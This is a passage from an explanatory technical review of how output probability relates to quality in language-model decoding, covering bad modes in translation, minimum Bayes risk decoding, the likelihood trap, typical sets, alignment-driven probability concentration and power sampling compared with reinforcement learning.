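The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one answer into the other. $u$ is 0 if everyone wrote the same answer, and 0.5 if turning one answer into another typically takes edits amounting to half its length. Translation had a higher $u$ than grammar correction at every sentence length, and $u$ rose with length in both tasks.

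They then trained the same type of network, a Transformer with 121 million parameters, on each task. Translation quality peaked at a beam of 4 and dropped sharply as the beam widened, while correction quality levelled off at a beam of about 10. In each of four translation directions, a beam of 500 still missed the most probable output for more than 20% of sentences, whereas for corrections every beam wider than 10 always found it. The correction model gave its most probable output 40% of the total probability on average. In translation, the 1,000 outputs from a very wide beam together held at least half of the probability for only a tiny fraction of sentences.

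Searching for the most probable output works well for grammar correction, so using a Transformer, or building a response one token at a time, does not inevitably make that output bad.

The number of valid answers may not account for the whole difference, because the tasks differ in other ways. A corrected sentence is about as long as the original, so a correction model is unlikely to learn a bias towards short outputs. Copying the input, a common failure in translation, would do little harm in correction because the input is already nearly right. Comparisons within a task avoid these problems. Among the translated sentences, a higher $u$ went with less total probability for the 100 most probable outputs (a rank correlation of −0.53), and more weakly with greedy search missing the mode (0.24). These correlations support the link between ambiguity and probability being spread over many outputs,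 but they don't measure whether the modes were good.

### A little noise can take over the mode

Yoshida and colleagues argue that a bad mode need not involve any modelling error. Suppose a model has learned the distribution behind its training text perfectly. A share $1-\varepsilon$ of that text consists of $N$ good outputs, all equally common, and the remaining share $\varepsilon$ consists of $M$ bad outputs, also equally common. The model then gives each good output a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/N$ and each bad one $\varepsilon/M$. The bad outputs come out on top when

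$$\frac{\varepsilon}{M} > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{N}, \qquad \text{which rearranges to} \qquad \varepsilon > \frac{M}{M+N}$$

If a short sentence has 20 good translations and 10 possible bad outputs, the most probable output is good as long as noise makes up less than 10/30, or a third, of the data. If the abstract of a scientific paper can be written in $2^{100}$ good ways, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and there are again 10 bad outputs, the most probable output is good only if the share of noise is below $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$. If one training example in a trillion is noise, each bad abstract is about $10^{17}$ times as probable as any good one, but a bad abstract would still appear only about once in a trillion samples from the model.

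The number of good outputs grows very fast with length, so the amount of noise needed to make a bad output the most probable one shrinks just as fast. That would explain why the most probable output is empty more often for long sentences.

The noise makes the most probable output bad only if it is repetitive. A source sentence has only one exact copy, and there is only one empty output, so all the probability of either kind of error falls on a single output. Varied noise instead makes the most probable output better than a typical sample. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model that has perfectly learned a collection of good 100-word stories, each equally common, in which every word has a 1 in 10 chance of being misspelt. A typical sample has ten spelling mistakes. The chance of a sample with none is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. (The paper gives $10^{-100}$, but that is the chance that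 every word is misspelt.) Yet the most probable output has no mistakes, because the correct spelling of each word is at least nine times as probable as any misspelling.

Neither sampling nor search is safer in general. Common sampling adjustments, such as a low temperature or a top-p threshold, protect against varied noise by suppressing improbable tokens. Search has no equally standard protection against repetitive noise, because length normalisation doesn't prevent copies.

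The evidence that noise causes copying is good, since Ott and colleagues produced the failure by adding copied sentences to clean data. The evidence that noise causes empty outputs is weaker. Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on short stories and used it to predict the final sentence. The most probable ending was empty for 28.7% of 1,571 stories, and the empty ending had an average probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000. The stories were much cleaner than typical translation data, and Yoshida and colleagues accept that this result "definitely represents model error".

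### How training favours short outputs

Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, removed every sentence pair with an empty side from their training data, so a perfect model would have given empty translations zero probability. With a beam size of 512, they still got empty outputs for about 52% of sentences when translating between German and English. They traced the problem to two features of training.

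One cause is label smoothing, a common technique for keeping models from becoming overconfident. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct token towards 1. Label smoothing at the usual setting pushes it towards 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the rest of the vocabulary. Each token of a good translation loses a little probability, and the losses compound over the sentence.

In the German-to-English model, label smoothing lowered the average log-probability of a token in the reference translation from −0.40 to −0.51, which lowers the total for a 20-token translation from about −8.0 to −10.2. The empty translation scored −8.94 without label smoothing and −9.41 with it, so it was less probable than the 20-token translation without label smoothing but more probable with it. But label smoothing is only a contributing cause. Without it, beam search still returned empty translations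 for 43% of sentences. Stahlberg and colleagues also trained their models without label smoothing, and wide beams still made the translations worse.

The other feature is the marker that ends every sentence. The model has to give this marker a probability close to 1 where the sentence should stop and close to 0 everywhere else. Because the same marker ends sentences of every length, the model also gives it some probability in positions where it never occurred in training, including the first. No training translation was empty, so the marker should have been among the least probable first tokens. But in the English-to-German model, its log-probability as the first token was −9.65, compared with −17.52 for the least probable token in the vocabulary, which made the marker about 2,600 times as probable.

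To test this, Shi, Xiao and Knight gave sentences of each length their own end marker, so that the marker for ten-token sentences, for example, could only end a sentence after ten tokens. The share of empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.0% for English to German and to 2.5% for German to English. They also exempted the new markers from label smoothing, so the separate markers may not account for the whole drop. But turning label smoothing off entirely had hardly changed the probability of the ordinary marker as the first token, so the separate markers probably account for most of it. Some bias towards short outputs remained, with translations averaging only 86% and 74% of the length of the references.

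Ambiguity also plays a part. In another test, without label smoothing, Shi, Xiao and Knight kept only the training pairs whose translation had one of the more common lengths for a source sentence of that size. Keeping the most common 75% of lengths cut empty outputs for English to German from 42.5% to 20%, and keeping 50% cut them to 1%. They think the end-of-sentence marker leaks less probability when the right length is easier to predict. The filter may also have helped by removing a lot of noise, since translations of unusual length are often wrong.

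*Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) provides similar evidence. It tested models that can give a token a probability of exactly zero, which ordinary models never do. These models ranked the empty translation above the beam search output much less often than ordinary models did.

Empty modes in translation thus seem to be mostly a modelling error, but a tiny one. A log-probability of −9.65 gives the empty translation a chance of about 1 in 15,500, and it is the mode only because no single good translation of a long sentence is more probable. Correcting the error would change the mode but leave the average sample almost unchanged, so bad outputs found by exact search are very weak evidence about the expected quality of what a model writes.

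### What lies beneath a bad mode

Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on language models responding to instructions, using 1,000 prompts and three models with 7 billion parameters each. LLaMA-7B was trained only to continue text, while Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of it that other developers fine-tuned to follow instructions and to chat.

| Model | Mode is empty | Average probability of an empty response |
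|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | 1 in 9,000 |
| Alpaca | 16% | 1 in 56,000 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 1 in 400,000 |

The paper's own figures suggest that fine-tuning helps a great deal, although the paper says that neither scale nor fine-tuning seems to reduce the problem. The improvement makes sense because the fine-tuning examples always contained a full response. Some kinds of bad mode remained, however. For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output". Guanaco's was often a fragment of the prompt, and LLaMA's often repeated the prompt.

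The number of valid answers mattered here too. Most of the prompts for which LLaMA had a non-empty mode were factual questions with a single answer, whereas the prompts that gave Alpaca and Guanaco empty modes were generally much more open-ended. *Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2023) also reports that these two models tended to have empty modes only when their sampled responses had low likelihoods, as one would expect if the model spread its probability over many responses. These are small models from 2023, and the rates of empty modes in current chat models may be very different.

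If the mode is bad, the next most probable outputs might be just as bad. In translation they generally are not. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the translation model's most probable outputs were:

| Length in tokens | Most probable output of that length | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Any | (empty) | −7.91 |
| 6 | Four people were killed. | −9.77 |
| 10 | A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people. | −10.63 |
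| 12 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | −9.60 |

The empty output is about five times as probable as the 12-token translation, which is fluent and contains everything in the headline. The story model behaved the same way. Thirty randomly selected endings, each the most probable of its length, were all grammatical and fitted the story. These results suggest that a few bad outputs are more probable than a large number of good ones, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that high-probability outputs are arbitrary.

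For longer translations, Yoshida and colleagues approximated exact search by adding a classifier to beam search. The classifier predicts, from a partial translation, how likely it is to finish at a chosen length. They compared this with a plain beam search forced to stop at exactly that length. With a beam of 5 and the reference's length as the target, the classifier version found the more probable translation for 62.5% of sentences, and the plain version did for 26.4%. The classifier version also scored higher on BLEURT, a neural network that compares the meaning of a translation with that of the reference, at 63.9 against 59.9. Its BLEU score was almost the same, at 17.3 against 17.4. So once the length was right, finding more probable translations did no harm and probably helped. Because the method needs the reference's length, it is useful for studying the model but not for practical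 translation.

A similar method worked for LLaMA-7B without fine-tuning. On 248 prompts, human raters preferred the guided output 55.0% of the time and the ordinary beam search output 30.5% of the time. This is weaker evidence about likelihood, because the classifier had learned from a reward model's scores, so it steered the search towards good responses in general as well as away from empty and repetitive ones.

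### Choosing the most representative sample

Searching under a condition such as length requires knowing in advance which bad outputs to rule out. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding avoids this by looking for the output that agrees best with everything else the model might have written. In the form that Eikema and Aziz used, it works as follows:

1. Sample a number of translations of the same sentence from the model.
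2. Take each sample in turn as a candidate, and score it against every sample as if that sample were the reference translation.
3. Average the scores for each candidate.
4. Output the candidate with the highest average.

With $S$ samples $y_1, \dots, y_S$ and a similarity score $g$, the choice is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h \in \{y_1, \dots, y_S\}} \; \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} g(h, y_s)$$

Suppose a model produces four samples, where A, B and C are reasonable translations and D is empty. A and B have a similarity of 0.8, A and C 0.7, and B and C 0.5. D has a similarity of 0 to the others, and every sample has a similarity of 1 to itself. The average similarities to all four samples are 0.625 for A, 0.575 for B, 0.55 for C and 0.25 for D. The method picks A and ranks D last, even if D is the most probable of the four.

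The name comes from decision theory, where risk means expected loss, and minimising it is the same as maximising the expected score. Searching for the mode is the special case where $g$ is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, because an output's expected score is then its probability. Mode-seeking therefore gives a good paraphrase of the right answer the same score as an empty string, which makes little sense for a task with many valid answers.

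MBR decoding favors outputs that belong to a group of similar outputs with high combined probability. A bad output that is highly probable on its own but unlike any other loses to a good one with many similar outputs. However, the method can't correct a mistake that most of the samples share.

In Eikema and Aziz's tests, MBR decoding with only 30 samples scored far better than a single sample. It beat beam search on average for Nepali and Sinhala but lost to it for German. The tests used METEOR both to choose the MBR translations and to grade them, so these scores may somewhat overstate how well MBR did.

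### Minimum Bayes risk decoding in 2025 and 2026

The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples, so 30 samples need 900 and 256 samples need 65,536. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports that much recent research tries to reduce this computation or improve the choice. Scores such as BLEU and COMET can also change when the candidate and the stand-in reference swap places, and the paper addresses this flaw by combining both directions. *Unveiling the Power of Source* (Lyu, Kamigaito and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant that uses the source sentence.

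Several teams also used the method to choose their final translations at WMT25, the 2025 round of the field's main annual competition. Zhang, Khater and colleagues (2025) did so for English to Japanese in *SYSTRAN @ WMT 2025 General Translation Task*, as did Shiroma (2025) in *SH at WMT25 General Machine Translation Task*.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) lists each team's methods and its best placing in the human evaluation. Wenyiil, a 14-billion-parameter system that used MBR decoding, placed between first and third for English to Ukrainian. Laniqo also used MBR decoding, and its best placing in any language pair was between 12th and 17th. The two systems started from different models and combined MBR decoding with other techniques, so the results don't show how much it helped.

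The best system overall was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won in 14 language pairs without MBR decoding. The organisers ran it and the other general-purpose language models at a temperature of zero, which amounts to greedy search. Its win shows that a strong model can produce excellent translations without comparing dozens of samples, though greedy search may not be enough by itself, since Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned before it translated.

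MBR decoding can also exploit flaws in the score it uses. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour teams that used MBR decoding or picked outputs with a quality estimator. The automatic and human rankings did differ. Shy-hunyuan-MT, for example, came first in all but one language pair on automatic scores but did considerably worse with human judges, though these selection methods may not be the reason. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) is an attempt to make MBR decoding less dependent on the quirks of its score.

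At the 2026 competition, Wu, Troshin and colleagues replaced these scores with language models acting as judges (*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, 2026). They had Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each translate a text eight times, with each attempt after the first meant to improve on the previous one. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared each model's eight translations in pairs, seeing every pair in both orders because judges often favour a translation for its position in the pair. The translation with the best win-loss record from each model advanced to a final round of comparisons, which chose between the two. MBR decoding also compares candidates with each other, but it measures how similar they are, whereas these judges decided which was better.

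They tested the judges on translations from the 2025 competition that people had already graded, with eight translations of each text from different systems. The best established quality estimator ordered only slightly more pairs correctly than incorrectly, by 5 percentage points for English to Chinese and 9 for English to Russian. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the differences were 22 and 31 points. It also picked the best of the eight translations 20% of the time for Chinese and 36% for Russian, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

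The estimators scored each translation separately instead of comparing samples with one another, so this did not directly test MBR decoding. But MBR decoding often relies on closely related scores, which may have the same problem when all the candidates are good. The judges are also far from reliable, and in the competition Gemini 3.5 Flash rated some of its own translations, which it may favour. The translation models' probabilities affected which candidates they wrote, but not the choice between them.

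## Probability and quality in open-ended text

In open-ended tasks, such as writing a story or giving advice, the most probable outputs are often bad too, but they are usually repetitive rather than missing text. Researchers have also measured quality across the whole range of likelihoods. For chat models, this matters more than the quality of the most probable output, because they sample their responses.

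### Repetition under beam search

Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They measured how much probability the model assigned to each kind of text using perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average negative log-likelihood per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the tokens had a geometric mean probability of 1 in 10. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

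| Text | Perplexity | Ends in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, beam 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Unmodified sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Top-p sampling, $p = 0.95$ | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Tokens from beam search had an average probability of about 0.68, compared with 0.08 for tokens in human text. Each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable, which keeps the loops going. Copied sentences in translation build up in much the same way. Wider beams produced fewer loops, but largely because their outputs were shorter. For one prompt, a beam width of 64 or more made GPT-2 stop immediately, so empty outputs also occur in open-ended text.

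Unmodified sampling, by contrast, produced text that was less probable than human text and often incoherent, since one nonsensical token gives the model a strange passage to continue. Top-p sampling removes most such tokens, and its text came closest to the perplexity of human text of the methods tested.

Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that human text is never the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious, so larger models trained the same way are unlikely to fix the problem. That may explain why human text is less predictable than beam search output, but it doesn't make repetitive loops inevitable. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (2024) found that aligned models repeat themselves far less even under greedy search, possibly because their fine-tuning examples contain little repetition.

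### Ratings rise with likelihood, then fall

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, asked people to rate text from across GPT-2's range of likelihoods. Given the first 20 words of a passage, the model generated exactly 30 more tokens, so differences in length could not affect the result. A pool of 146 crowdworkers rated 100 of these continuations on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

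Average ratings rose with likelihood up to a log-likelihood of about −58 (an average token probability of 0.14) and then fell. The paper calls this the "likelihood trap". For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a continuation with a log-likelihood of −74 was reasonable, while one at −14 mostly repeated the prompt. For another prompt, the continuation at −229 was gibberish, the one at −86 was reasonable, and the one at −23 was repetitive.

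Less than 0.5% of the model's probability lay beyond the turning point, so across nearly everything GPT-2 would write by itself, more probable text tended to be better. Ott and colleagues found the same pattern in translation. On reasoning problems, *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) likewise concludes that probability is better for filtering out bad answers than for choosing the best one by maximising it. The exact turning point is uncertain, though. It comes from only 100 continuations, and for some prompts nearly half of the samples may lie beyond it.

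Zhang and colleagues then tried to use the rising part of the curve. Their method reweighted whole continuations in favour of more probable ones and discarded any beyond the turning point. In a comparison with over 38,000 paired ratings, it did worse than temperature, top-k and top-p sampling, which suggests that likelihood was not what made text good in that range.

In a further test, raters compared pairs of equally likely continuations, one sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and the other without any adjustment, and preferred the low-temperature one. A low temperature must therefore improve text in some way that total likelihood doesn't capture. One plausible reason is that a continuation can contain a terrible token and still have a high total likelihood if the rest is very predictable, whereas a low temperature makes terrible tokens rare at every step.

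### Typical text

Information theory suggests why the best text might have a middling likelihood. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone flips it 100 times. The most probable sequence is all heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about $10^{28}$ sequences with 60 heads and 40 tails. The number of heads is between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time, and 100 heads will almost certainly never occur.

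The information content of a text $y$ under a model $q$ is its negative log-likelihood, and the entropy of the model is the average information content of its samples:

$$I(y) = -\log q(y), \qquad H(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[I(y)\big]$$

For long sequences of flips of a coin biased toward heads, nearly all the probability is on sequences whose information content per flip is close to the entropy per flip. These sequences make up the typical set. The all-heads sequence is not in it, because its information content per flip is too far below the entropy.

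Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, propose that human-like text has an information content close to the entropy, since text with much less information is dull and text with much more is hard to follow. They note that the theorem about typical sets doesn't strictly apply to language models, because they violate its assumptions, so the idea needs its own evidence.

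In one study, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write stories, used another model to summarise news, and generated text with several search and sampling methods. Five people rated each of 200 outputs per method and task. The researchers estimated the entropy for each prompt by averaging the information content of 100 samples. The information content of human-written texts and the best-rated outputs clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated outputs tended to fall below it because they were too probable. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy also had higher average ratings than those outside it.

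This is good evidence for only half of the hypothesis, that overly probable text is bad. Fewer than 5% of the texts had more information than that interval allows, so there is little evidence about overly surprising text. A typical information content is also not enough to make text good. Unmodified samples have it almost by definition, yet Zhang and colleagues' raters scored them lowest. In Holtzman and colleagues' data, human text was considerably more probable than GPT-2's own samples, so the information content of human text does not always match the model's entropy exactly.

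*Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) applies the idea to single tokens, favouring those whose information content is close to the average expected at that step. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (Li and Xu, 2026) applies a related idea to preference training. It modifies SimPO, a relative of DPO that trains a model to give preferred responses a higher average log-likelihood per token than dispreferred ones. Li and Xu replace that average with a reward for log-likelihoods that vary widely over the response but change smoothly between neighbouring tokens.

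On a benchmark that adjusts for length, this raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against an older GPT-4 from 26.0% to 49.0%. SimPO reached 51.9%, but the difference between the two methods may be noise. So a loss can improve a model about as much as SimPO does without directly rewarding high likelihood. But this doesn't confirm the underlying theory that people prefer evenly spread information. When Li and Xu rewarded evenness over the whole response, as the theory suggests, the Llama model got worse.

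### Reward and the reference model's likelihood

None of the text in the rating studies came from a model with preference training. A response from such a model has two distinct likelihoods, one under the aligned model that wrote it and one under the reference model that training started from. In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) derive a link between reward and likelihood under the reference model.

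The derivation rearranges the equation behind DPO, in which $\pi^*$ is the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective:

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

The left side is the log-likelihood under the aligned model, the first term on the right is the log-likelihood under the reference model, and $\log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt. So if two responses are equally probable under the aligned model, the one with the higher reward is less probable under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, if its reward is 0.2 higher, it is about a seventh ($e^{-2}$) as probable under the reference model as the other response.

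Responses sampled from the aligned model aren't all equally probable, but their average is predictable. Draw $N$ responses from $\pi^*$. As $N$ grows, their average information content under $\pi^*$ approaches its entropy $H$. The chance of missing by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $V/(N\varepsilon^2)$, where $V$ is the variance of the information content. Substituting the equation above gives

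$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x) \;+\; \frac{1}{\beta N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x,y_i) \;\approx\; \log Z(x) - H$$

The right side doesn't depend on which responses were sampled, so among typical sets of samples, a higher average reward goes with a lower average likelihood under the reference model. The same holds for DPO, which has the same ideal solution.

Tan and colleagues call this a trade-off between probability and quality, but it does not imply that good responses are improbable under the aligned model. If two responses are equally probable under the reference model, the first equation makes the one with the higher reward more probable under the aligned model. The equation assumes that training reached the ideal solution. For a real model, one can always define a reward that makes the equation true, but that reward may differ from what people want.

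They tested the prediction on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with RLHF, along with its reference model and the reward model from its training. They sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts under 25 combinations of temperature and method for cutting off improbable tokens. They then resampled each set of 2,000 responses many times to get 50,000 pairs of averages. Average reward and average log-likelihood under the reference model had a correlation of −0.93.

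This correlation is weaker evidence than 50,000 pairs would suggest, because the pairs come from only 25 sets of responses and the correlation mostly compares 25 settings. The derivation treats the average likelihood under the aligned model as fixed, but changing the temperature changes it. The study used the reward model, not human ratings, to measure quality. The reward model's average scores were higher at high temperatures, whereas Zhang and colleagues' human raters preferred GPT-2's text at low temperatures.

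Across individual responses, the relationship was the opposite of the one between group averages. Responses with higher probability under the reference model tended to have higher rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.38. This kind of reversal is known as Simpson's paradox, and it means a researcher could use the same data to report that likelihood and quality are positively or negatively correlated.

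### How concentrated aligned models are

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many ways forward a model has at each step. Their branching factor is

$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{H}{N}\right)$$

where $H$ is now the entropy of the model's whole outputs and $N$ is their length in tokens. If $B$ is 2, the model is as uncertain as if it chose each token by flipping a fair coin. With a temperature of 1 and a top-p threshold of 0.9, the aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 had branching factors two to five times lower than the versions without alignment training. At the start of a response the drop could be as large as from 12 to 1.2.

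Supervised fine-tuning often lowers the branching factor more than preference training does. In one set of models writing stories, supervised fine-tuning lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO or reinforcement learning then lowered it to about 2.17. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning cut it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%, but for the 13-billion-parameter version DPO had the larger effect.

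In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) had 28 models continue published short stories one sentence at a time, with unmodified sampling. The human author's next sentence typically had two to four times the negative log-likelihood of the model's. This ratio rose after instruction tuning for most model families, from 2.2 to 3.3 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, but barely changed for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small. GPT-2's samples had been less probable than human text, but that comparison used web pages, which are more predictable than literary fiction.

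Sui also reports a very slight tendency for more surprising sentences to be better. The rank correlation between surprise and quality, as scored by a model trained on experts' preferences, was about 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for model text. In about a third of cases, quality peaked at a high level of surprise and then declined.

A narrower choice of tokens doesn't necessarily mean a narrower range of ideas, so other researchers have compared the meanings of responses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports results from 13 versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, with 16 responses sampled per prompt. The final reasoning model kept 38% of the original model's diversity of meaning, and the final instruction-following model kept 34%. For the reasoning model, nearly all the loss came from supervised fine-tuning on text from just two other models.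 The instruction-following model lost 38% in supervised fine-tuning and another 23% in DPO.

In story writing, average quality rose while diversity fell. The 16 samples from the original model amounted to 6.9 distinct stories, and those from the final models to about 2.6. A judge model chose the final models' stories more than 97% of the time.

Other studies reach different conclusions about which training stage reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, 40% to 79% of questions in a truthfulness test got responses that all meant the same thing. The training data may explain the disagreement. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can make outputs more or less varied, depending on the model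 and the dataset.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that models that assigned higher probability to held-out examples of their fine-tuning data produced less varied outputs, and that training on more examples reduced variety further. Larger models fit the examples more closely and ended up less diverse, although without this training they were no less diverse than small ones. Measuring only the likelihood of good examples would have shown steady improvement and missed the loss of variety.

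Preference data can narrow a model as well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators systematically favour familiar text. Suppose the reward is true quality $s(x,y)$ plus a bonus of $\alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for familiarity. The ideal solution then becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{s(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

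If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, training squares the reference model's probabilities. A response that was twice as probable as an equally good alternative becomes four times as probable as that alternative.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) argues that the KL penalty causes majority preferences to crowd out minority ones. If 60% of people prefer response A to response B, then under the Bradley-Terry assumption A's reward is $\log 1.5$ higher than B's. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$ and equal starting probabilities, the ideal model writes A about 58 times as often as B ($1.5^{10}$), even though 40% of people prefer B.

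### Whether the mode gets closer to ordinary responses

If alignment concentrates a model's probability on few enough responses, its most probable response might be similar to its usual ones, and the evidence from translation would matter less. Grammar correction is a precedent, since models for that task concentrate probability on a few outputs and searching for the most probable one works well.

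Yang and colleagues found that alignment training reduced the accuracy lost by switching from cautious to unmodified sampling on science and mathematics questions. Llama 3 70B fell from 78.0% to 63.5% without alignment training, but only from 78.5% to 75.9% with it. The effect is weaker in small models, since the aligned Llama 3.1 8B still fell from 63.0% to 50.5%. Yoshida found that the most likely outputs of fine-tuned LLaMA models were usually good when they weren't empty. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* reports that some deterministic methods beat every sampling method on general instructions, but those methods adjust the model's scores instead of simply maximising likelihood.

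Even when a model concentrates its probability on few continuations, a long response can be less probable than an empty one. With a branching factor of 1.2 throughout, a typical 100-token response has a likelihood of about 1 in 83 million. In Yoshida and colleagues' tests, the chat model Guanaco gave an empty response an average probability of 1 in 400,000, which is about 200 times higher. Compared with that figure, a typical response becomes less probable than an empty one after about 19 tokens if the branching factor is 2, and after about 71 tokens if it is 1.2. The mode would stay non-empty up to somewhat greater lengths, because the most probable full response is more probable than a typical one. Newer models may also give empty responses less probability. But concentration on this scale only raises the length at which an empty response becomes more probable, and chat responses often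 run to hundreds of tokens.

Comparing meanings instead of exact strings gives a different result. In the stories that Karouzos and colleagues sampled from the reasoning model, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Much of the remaining spread in an aligned model's probability may therefore be across different wordings of similar content. Its single most probable string could still be highly unusual, even if nearly all of its samples say much the same thing.

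## Probability and correctness in problems with a checkable answer

The best evidence for favouring likely responses comes from problems where a program can check the answer, such as competition mathematics, coding exercises and multiple-choice science questions. On some of these, favouring an ordinary model's more probable responses raises accuracy almost as much as reinforcement learning does. But the benefit depends on the problem, and accuracy can fall if likelihood is pushed too far.

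### Sharpening whole responses

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed sampling from the power distribution, which raises the model's probability for each complete response to a power $\alpha$ and rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is ordinary sampling. Larger values sharpen the distribution. If one response is 3 times as probable as another, it becomes 9 times as probable at $\alpha = 2$ and 81 times at $\alpha = 4$. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, all the probability moves to the mode.

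Sampling at a temperature of $1/\alpha$ also raises token probabilities to the power $\alpha$, but it rescales them at every token, whereas the power distribution rescales once, over complete responses. The resulting distributions over responses are therefore different. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that writes two-token responses using only the tokens a and b. The first token is a with probability 0.6. After an a, the second token is a with probability 0.9, but after a b, both tokens are equally likely.

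| | aa | ab | ba | bb | Total starting with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Temperature 1/2 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Power distribution, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

At the first token, low-temperature sampling depends only on the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The power distribution also depends on what follows, and it gives b less probability because neither response that starts with b is very probable by itself. Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, where a probable early step may lead only to weak continuations.

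The sum over all possible responses is too large to compute, so Karan and Du approximate the power distribution with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. It needs only the ratio of two responses' probabilities, from which the sum cancels. Their version works as follows:

1. Generate a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of $1/\alpha$.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and regenerate everything from there on.
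3. Replace the old text $y$ with the new text $y'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y' \mid x)^\alpha\, q(y \mid y')}{p(y \mid x)^\alpha\, q(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add the next block.

Here $q(y' \mid y)$ is the probability that step 2 turns $y$ into $y'$. The procedure needs no answer key, reward model or further training. For responses averaging 679 tokens, it generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

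### Results against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared power sampling with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The GRPO models had trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The table gives results for two of the three models they tested, with $\alpha = 4$ and one final response per prompt. The first three benchmarks measure accuracy. AlpacaEval 2.0 covers general requests and measures a length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with a language model as judge.

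| Model and method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (coding) | GPQA (science) | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% | 2.4% |
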